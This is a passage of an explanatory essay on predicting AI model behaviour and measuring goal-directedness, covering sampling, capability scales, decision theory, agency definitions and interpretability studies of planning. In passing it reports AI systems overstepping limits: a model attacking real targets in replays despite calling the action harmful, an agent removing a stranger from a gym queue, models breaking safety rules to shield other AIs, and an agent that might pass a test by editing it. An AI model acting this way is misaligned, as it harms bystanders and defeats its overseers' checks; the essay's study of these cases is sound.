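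The reasoning figures don't fit together well either. For the same model, the greedy answer is right 67% of the time, and at least one of 16 samples is right 82% of the time. In every 100 questions, sampling must therefore have found a correct answer to at least 15 of the 33 that greedy decoding got wrong. That is at least 45%, but the text gives the highest share as nearly a third. Even when one of the 16 samples is right, it only helps a user who can recognise it.

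Greedy testing can also make a model look worse than it is. At temperature 1, the sorter labels the kettle email "refund" 67% of the time, while greedy decoding always does. If "refund" were the wrong label, the sorter would fail every greedy test on this email, even though a customer would get a different label, possibly the right one, a third of the time.

*Stochastic CHAOS* gives reasons not to rely on a single output, though it presents them as a case against deterministic inference. On a deterministic server, a tester can draw 1,000 replies with 1,000 different seeds, estimate q from them, and then replay any harmful reply exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is essential for purposes such as regression tests and audits.

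### Predicting success on a particular task

The company can use a failure rate to predict how many replies will go wrong, but not which emails need a human. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a model will succeed on each task. They point out that an average score is of little use for this. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but that average does not show how likely it is to solve the easiest problem or the hardest.

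Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate tasks from 0 to 5 or higher on 18 scales, using a written rubric for each scale. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the task is. A nineteenth rating measures how hard it would be to guess the answer. They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and recorded which ones each of 15 models answered correctly. For each model, they then trained a predictor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings.

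They illustrate the idea with four abilities. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing the levels also gives a reason for the failure, which a probability alone doesn't.

The study measures the forecasts by their AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen task the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

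| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The task's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| An average of the task's word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, all three methods that use information about the task do well. The ratings are most useful on new tasks, which is also when a company most needs a forecast, but the predictor still puts one pair in four in the wrong order there. Its probabilities were quite accurate for groups of tasks, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. If it gives each of 100 emails a 90% chance of a good reply, about 90 should get one, but it can't be used to identify the ten that won't.

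Models that reason before they answer were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of varied and difficult tasks in their data. If so, better data would help, but the problem is likely to be worse for today's much stronger models. The ADeLe Team, which develops the method, acknowledges that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version and asks other researchers to help build new versions.

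Rating a task on 18 scales also takes computation, and for a one-word label, it would probably take less computation to run the sorter and look at the answer. A forecast is more worthwhile before a long agent run, or when a failure would have serious consequences.

Forecasts of whether an agent will fail can be competitive with monitoring even when they are made before the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* describes a predictor that uses only facts about the task and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. That is within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent during the run, so some of those systems may mostly be detecting hard tasks rather than runs that have gone wrong. Knowing that a task is hard is more useful for deciding whether to start a run than whether to stop one, since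 the same agent may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next.

Other researchers have built on the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) turns from what models can do to what they tend to do (their propensities). The company needs to forecast both, because a model that can write a reply within the refund rules may still tend to promise too much.

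### A model's own statements

Asking a model what it would do with a given prompt requires a separate call with a different prompt, and nothing in the computation forces the two outputs to agree.

According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in October 2026 that a model often called an action harmful when asked about it, but still took the action when researchers replayed the situation and let it continue. The model's stated judgement was therefore not a reliable way to predict its behaviour.

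Counting what the model did in replays is more informative than relying on its statements. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, in Anthropic's separate analysis, the model began the action in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These rates apply to that situation, and the institute's study covered only cybersecurity tests. A model's statements may be a better guide elsewhere, but someone has to check them against its behaviour before relying on them.

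### The result a goal-seeking system will reach

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict the moves of either, and would guess the same next move for both. The belief is still testable, because it predicts that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

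The same reasoning applies to a strong chess engine. Chess ratings even put a number on the forecast. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If an engine is rated 800 Elo points above its opponent, its expected score is 0.99. Someone who knows only the two ratings can confidently predict the winner without knowing how the engine works or what its first move will be.

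Yudkowsky gives the example of getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where the trip starts. We normally predict a system by working forward from its present state. Here the passenger instead needs to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, knows the city, and plans well enough to get there. Dennett calls predicting a system from its assumed beliefs and goals the intentional stance.

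A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that the share of heads in many coin flips is just as predictable, although a coin has no goal. The commenter is right that an unpredictable path to a predictable result doesn't show that a system has a goal.

A forecast based on a goal can stay correct after a disturbance that would make a forecast based on the steps wrong. If the friend takes a wrong turn or finds a road closed, they choose another route and still get to the airport. But if the first 100 of 1,000 coin flips all come up heads, the later flips don't compensate, and the expected number of heads rises from 500 to 550.

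Knowing the goal can help predict the result of an agent loop. If a competent coding agent is asked to make a failing test pass, a developer can often predict that the test will pass without being able to predict a line of the code. The forecast depends on how far the agent's ability exceeds what the task requires, just as the chess forecast depends on the gap between the engines' ratings. For two equally rated engines, the rating formula gives an expected score of 0.5, and knowing that both play to win doesn't help predict which will win.

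Predicting a result from a goal also depends on identifying the right goal. An engine with its scoring reversed will lose to a beginner as reliably as the normal engine wins, so an observer who assumes it is trying to win will predict the wrong result. The coding agent might make the test pass by changing the test, which is the predicted result but not the one the developer wanted. An observer who is right about the goal may still know little about how it will be reached. The passenger can be sure of catching the flight without knowing whether the friend will drive through a red light on the way.

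## Can a fixed function pursue a goal?

A fixed function always gives the same output for the same input, but it can still respond to obstacles that are part of its input. For example, if the input includes whether a road is closed, the function can choose one route when the road is open and another when it is closed, as a driver would. In a large class of problems studied in decision theory, no strategy that uses chance can beat the best fixed function.

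### The best policy needs no chance

The result concerns Markov decision processes, which have a set of states and a set of actions. Each action in each state has a reward and a probability of leading to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a random policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. It is discounted if a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, for some γ between 0 and 1.

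Every finite, discounted Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state.

Suppose a cleaning robot's battery is either high or low, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Cleaning earns 2 points. If the battery is high, cleaning leaves it low half the time. If the battery is low, cleaning makes the robot break down half the time, and it never earns anything again. Charging earns nothing and makes the battery high. The best policy is to clean when the battery is high and charge when it is low, which is worth 13.8 points from a high battery and 12.4 from a low one. Cleaning once on a low battery and then following the best policy is worth only 7.6. If the robot instead tossed a coin once on a low battery to choose between charging and cleaning, then followed the best policy, it would get the average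 of 12.4 and 7.6, which is 10.

The general proof uses the same comparison. Let V(s) be the highest expected total that any policy can reach from state s. The value of taking action a in state s, and then continuing as well as possible, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where r is the reward and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A random choice is worth a weighted average of these values, and an average can't exceed its largest term. So a policy loses nothing by always taking an action with the highest Q. If several actions tie, it can take the first in alphabetical order every time.

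Discounting prevents such a policy from postponing its reward forever. A policy that makes these choices for n steps and then continues as well as possible earns exactly V. Making the same choices forever changes only the rewards after step n, which count at most γⁿ as much, and γⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows.

A lookup table can therefore pursue a goal perfectly. The robot's table has two rows, and the robot needs no memory, search or learning to use them.

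The theorem assumes that the policy receives the full state as input. Suppose a robot without memory starts in one of two identical-looking rooms, with the exit between them. If it always goes left, it escapes from the right-hand room but pushes against a wall forever in the left-hand one. If it picks left or right at random at each step, it eventually escapes from either room. The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't adapt to the policy. Opponents in poker can adapt, so a player can still gain by bluffing at random.

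The theorem doesn't show that every lookup table pursues a goal. Any table is optimal for a reward that gives one point for doing whatever the table says. We need some way to tell the robot's table from one filled in at random.

### Comparing two explanations

Under Dennett's test, we can take the intentional stance toward a system if treating it as if it had goals helps us predict it. The alternatives are the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of, and the design stance, which uses what the system was designed to do. The test doesn't depend on whether the system is frozen or deterministic.

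Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the test to three examples from Dennett. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. This network plays well just by reacting to the position on the board, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, takes a few words to state.

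Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A "device" follows a table of reactions, and an "agent" usually takes a best action for some goal. If the two are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test of this used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic tables. An agent heads for one of the balloons but occasionally makes mistakes.

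When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored a device by hundreds of millions to one. A simple deterministic machine could have produced either path, so determinism doesn't settle whether the triangle counts as an agent or a device. For a hundred random moves, the probability of a device was 92%, since neither explanation fitted the moves well. The triangle could also count as an agent without being efficient. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds still favored an agent by about 100,000 to one.

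The answer depends on the list of goals. If "run in circles" had been on it, the circling triangle might have counted as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability that depends on what the observer already knows and assumes.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system is an agent only if it would switch to another policy when its actions had different effects. Looking at its actual behaviour therefore isn't enough to identify an agent. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but only by accident, because it would not be bigger if the pipe were wider.

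They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that learns about the change will switch to the left and still get the cheese 70% of the time, while a mouse with a frozen policy will keep going right and get it 30% of the time.

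By this definition, a frozen policy is usually not an agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement-learning system together with its training as an agent, but generally not the policy that training produces. They think simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

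It is not always clear whether a policy has changed, because the answer can depend on what counts as its input. Suppose a sign tells the mouse where the cheese usually is, and a frozen policy goes left or right according to the sign. The policy never changes if the sign is part of the input, but if the sign is part of the set-up, the mouse's behaviour adapts to a new set-up. The same problem arises for a language model with frozen weights when its prompt describes new consequences for its actions.

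*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, makes a related objection. The older method requires the observer to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese is. The observer can draw the same situation with or without those labels, but the method finds an agent in only one of the drawings. *Discovering Agents* itself says that the result depends on which variables the observer includes.

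### The thermostat dispute

Abel and colleagues think this kind of dependence is unavoidable. In their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

The fourth condition matters most for a fixed function. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder, but it always gives the same output under the same conditions. It is therefore adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

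Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject this view, because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence. The best poker player can lose through bad luck, and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. They therefore sort systems by how they process information:

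- **Class I** systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- **Class II** systems have memory, but the rule that combines memory and input never changes.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule as a result of their activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them necessarily are. A frozen policy is in Class I or II, so it can't be an agent, no matter how well it plays Go.

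The classes are less objective than they look. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, as an example of Class II. The distinction is defensible if the bang-bang thermostat has a gap between its two switching temperatures, because it must then remember whether the heating is on. But they also put recurrent neural networks in Class III. After training, such a network applies the same rule at every step and only its memory changes, which fits the definition of Class II.

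There is a more general problem. They describe the simplest Class III system, apart from noise, by

output at time t = Tₜ(input at time t)

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, output at time t)

where T is the changing rule and G says how it changes. But G itself stays the same. If we count T as part of the system's memory, the system has a fixed rule after all: apply T to the input, then update T using G. That makes it Class II. So the class depends on what we choose to call the rule and what we call the memory, which is just the kind of dependence on the observer that Kagan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

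Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, goes further still, requiring perception, intent, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraints, and feedback that revises the other four. This is a theoretical proposal from an AI company, without experiments.

| Account | What it asks | Thermostat | Frozen policy that plays well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett; Orseau and colleagues | Does a goal explain the behaviour better than a list of reactions? | Borderline | Agent, if the goal explains more |
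| Kenton and colleagues | Would it change its policy if its actions had other effects? | Not an agent without its designers | Usually not an agent without its training |
| Abel and colleagues | Which reference frame has the observer chosen? | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Kagan and colleagues | Does its own activity change its rule? | Not an agent | Not an agent |

Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent", which often means more than "goal-directed". A frozen policy can fail to be an agent under two of these accounts even though the results of its choices explain those choices very well, as with the robot that charges its low battery. The robot will do the same thing next whether we attribute the goal to its designers, its training or the policy itself.

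### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's idea and ask how much better we can predict a system if we assume it pursues a certain goal. Their measure takes four steps.

1. Choose a goal and express it as a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each possible level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
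3. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with guessing uniformly at random.

For a single decision D with n options, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ log m(D | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here, s is what the system observes, m ranges over the policies from step 2, and E is the average over what the system does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

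Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse can see where it is, and it goes toward the cheese with probability p. A model that predicts "toward" with probability q earns, on average and in bits,

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1

This is highest when q equals p, so the mouse's score is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit. The score falls to 0.53 at p = 0.9, 0.28 at p = 0.8 and 0 at p = 0.5.

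Removing randomness from a good policy therefore raises its goal-directedness score. Suppose that in every situation, a language model at temperature 1 has a 90% chance of picking the option that serves some goal. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), it would always pick that option, and its score would rise from 0.53 to 1. Setting the temperature to 0 to make the model a passive tool would make it more goal-directed by this measure.

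Determinism isn't enough for a high score, though. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, is deterministic, but it gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for that goal. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53, because avoiding the cheese that often is as unlikely to be an accident as reaching it that often. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative in such cases.

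One test of the measure used a small grid world in which the system tries to reach a goal square while the wind pushes it toward a cliff. When the system had a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, its score for the intended goal was 2.4. The score fell to 0.95 at 30% and 0.20 at 50%. A second test made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it. The score of the best policy generally fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. It went from 37.8 for one goal square to 16.8 for three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 for four.

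They also prove that an observer needn't wait for distant results to check for goal-directedness. If a system can affect next week's result only through tomorrow's state, it must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward that result.

The main weakness is that the score depends on the chosen outcome. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be any function of its own actions, for the same reason that every lookup table is optimal for some reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little. For the email sorter, the outcome should be something beyond the label, such as how long customers wait for an answer. A low score doesn't rule out a goal, since the observer may have measured the wrong outcome. The score also describes behaviour only in the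 situations the observer tested.

### Do language models use their full ability?

A mouse with a poor sense of smell gets a low score even if it does its best. To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

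GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices give a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model could build one of 17.4 cm if it used all its skills but builds one of 16.6 cm. Its score is (16.6 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or about 0.67. A weak model can still score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

The tests took place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. There were four main tasks:

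- **Information gathering:** build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** also build the two towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appear.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights at the start.

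The researchers also tested each skill alone, such as estimating one block's height or building a tower as instructed. They then simulated 10,000 runs to work out how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of their own abilities on some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

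The clearest sign was the number of measurements. Averaging nine readings of a block cuts the typical error to a third, yet every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then built a poor tower without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was higher than 10 cm.

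Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text in the larger tasks didn't explain the decline. A lack of skill didn't fully explain it either. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo built a specified tower almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the tower. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouragement didn't bring it close to full use of its abilities.

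The shortfall may have other explanations. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal very well. The method also assumes that a small task requires less motivation than a large one. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models kept inventing the simulator's replies. All eight models tested are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking.

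A low score in these tests doesn't come from randomness. A policy that always measured every block exactly once would be consistent but still waste most of its ability to measure.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness as a property of a system itself. In their view, a measure such as MacDermott and colleagues' shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

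In some of their examples, nothing the system does matters. If the grid has no cheese, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is also an optimal strategy. They conclude that such a measure can't distinguish pursuing the goal from acting aimlessly.

The formula handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If every policy earns the same utility, the most random policy that earns it is uniform guessing. Uniform guessing is then the only candidate in step 3, and step 4 compares it with itself, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, which makes all behaviours "equally goal-directed". But a score of 0 means the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, which is correct for a mouse falling into a black hole.

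Another of their arguments is that the method becomes impractical with several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. This is a serious practical limit, especially for AI systems that deal with people. But there may still be a fact to measure, since many well-defined quantities are too hard to compute.

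Their argument about the detail of goals is the hardest to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it be satisfied with owning the cheese and eating it later? An observer can always split a goal into finer ones that fit the same behaviour. (They also doubt that researchers can settle the matter by looking for goals inside a network.)

The problem occurs in MacDermott and colleagues' own grid world. When the goal covered four squares, the best policy scored 18.9 for that goal. A search through other possible goals found one for which the same policy scored about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its path better than the four-square goal did.

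The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a stated choice and still be objective in a useful sense. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to another car, but two people who agree on that will get the same number. Similarly, two people who agree on the outcome, the possible goals and the test situations will get the same goal-directedness score, though no single score holds for every choice. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this when they say that the measures may be useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

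Further tests can separate goals that look the same at first. In the grid world, a tester could start the system right next to one of the more distant goal squares. If it enters that square, the wider goal explains its behaviour better. If it walks past toward the usual ones, the narrower goal does. The test works without changing the policy, because a fixed table already contains an action for every starting square.

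## Are language-model calls shaped by goals?

Suppose the company's reply writer keeps offering refunds to customers who aren't owed them. The offers seem to serve a goal, such as keeping customers happy. That goal could have entered the model call in three ways.

The prompt may state it, in an instruction such as "keep the customer from leaving".

When a language model's output seems to pursue a goal, the model may be imitating someone who has that goal. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. People write to persuade, sell and apologise, so a model that continues their texts accurately also continues their attempts to get what they want. For example, a reply written in the voice of a friendly shop assistant may be generous because friendly shop assistants are often generous.

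Training may also have selected for the result itself. After pretraining, developers usually score the model's outputs, often using people's ratings, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the raters liked replies that gave customers what they asked for, these adjustments strengthened whatever in the network produced such replies, even if nobody stated a goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how imitation and reward can each give an AI system goals that its designers did not intend.

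### Telling the three sources apart

A tester can change one source at a time. The simplest change is to delete or reverse the instruction about keeping customers. If the unearned refunds stop, the instruction was at least part of the cause. The tester can also keep the instruction and change the character, for example to a strict auditor. If only the shop assistant is generous, the model is probably imitating what shop assistants write.

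The effect of training on outcomes is harder to test, because the tester needs the version of the model from before that training. If the earlier version follows the refund rules and the later one breaks them regardless of the instruction or the character it plays, the scoring is the likely cause. The best experiment would be to train two copies of the earlier version with different scoring rules and compare their replies, but few people outside the company that made the model can do this.

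The sources also interact. Scoring helps make a model follow instructions, and it can change which character the model imitates when the prompt doesn't name one. Removing either the instruction or the reward training might therefore stop the refunds.

Goals can explain real incidents even without such experiments. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an ABC News report about a man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man hadn't asked it to do this, but the goal in his prompt explains it well.

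Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could explain a different kind of behaviour, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. They argue that this behaviour doesn't seem to serve the user's goal. That is evidence against the prompt as the source, but reward training and imitation both remain possible explanations.

### Look-ahead in one pass of a chess network

Researchers can also look for goal-directed computation inside a network. Chess is a convenient place to start, because we know what planning a move involves.

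Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives one position, passes it through 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. It can't play a move and evaluate the resulting position, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

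The network might do this with rules of thumb, or it might look ahead and work out what will happen next. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving away the knight goes against the usual rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, since these are the most likely to need looking ahead.

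The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it once on a puzzle and once on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added. They chose alterations that had a large effect on this network's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. Then they repeated the original run with the numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered run. If this makes the correct move less probable, the network needed the information stored for that square.

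The square where the player's *next* move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to only 37%.

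A second experiment examined attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the network. One attention component often moved information from the later move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting this one link out of about 1.5 million to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a small program, called a probe, to read the later move from the network's internal numbers. The probe found the right landing square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

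These experiments used difficult puzzles and followed one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this depends heavily on the position.

Finding such a computation is still not enough to predict the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen at each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the correct move but the network output a different one. The look-ahead worked much as it does in solved puzzles, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. Shifting the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats led it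 to solve 71.7% of these puzzles. The same shift made it fail some puzzles it had solved before, though far fewer than it gained.

An observer who had found the look-ahead and concluded "it will play the winning sacrifice" would have been wrong in all 8,648 cases.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes a line of verse, rather than looking for one only when it reaches the end. It does this even though language models produce one token at a time.

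The researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few texts, so researchers can often tell what it represents from those texts. They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

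An active feature might have no effect, so the researchers changed the features in the original model. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" instead. This changed the last word, but only if they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words, such as "like", which prepares for the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in the chosen word 70% of the time. It did so even when the word spoiled the rhyme. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote one ending in "verdant green". (One of the printed successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.)

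In this example, the result helps explain the model's choice of words. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

Follow-up studies on open models have found much less planning. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6..., a probe can probably read future numbers from its internal state, although the task needs no plan. They therefore count a representation of a future word as planning only if it causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

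In their simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". It must choose "an" before it can write "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for the future noun made correct "an" answers less likely, and multiplying those features by five often corrected wrong answers. Choosing "an" to fit the noun that follows is a very short plan, but it meets both conditions.

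Rhyming couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The rest of the line also changed, but the changes didn't prepare for the new rhyme. When the last word was removed, the models were about as likely to end the old wording with the new rhyme as they were to end the new wording with it. They seemed to plan little at the start of the line and to retrieve the right sound from earlier text only near the end.

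Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, a probe at the line break could detect information about the upcoming rhyme. To see whether the models used it, the researchers replaced the internal state at one position with the state from a run heading for a different rhyme. Only the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma-3 relied on the information there. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the experiment with injected features on small open models. Across 8,640 generated lines, interventions at the line break could control the next token, but the effect faded before the end of the line and did not change the rhyme, which those models chose when they reached it.

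*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports planning mechanisms in open models similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As a different kind of evidence, it notes that when a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write reasoning that justifies it, so the suggested answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model stated it as a conclusion.

The evidence suggests that some models sometimes choose words to fit what comes later in the sentence, and larger models seem to do it more. The negative results come mostly from models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they aren't good evidence about the leading models. The positive results don't show that models plan every sentence, and a model can probably write most of an email about a kettle one phrase at a time.

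### Sampling happens after the computation

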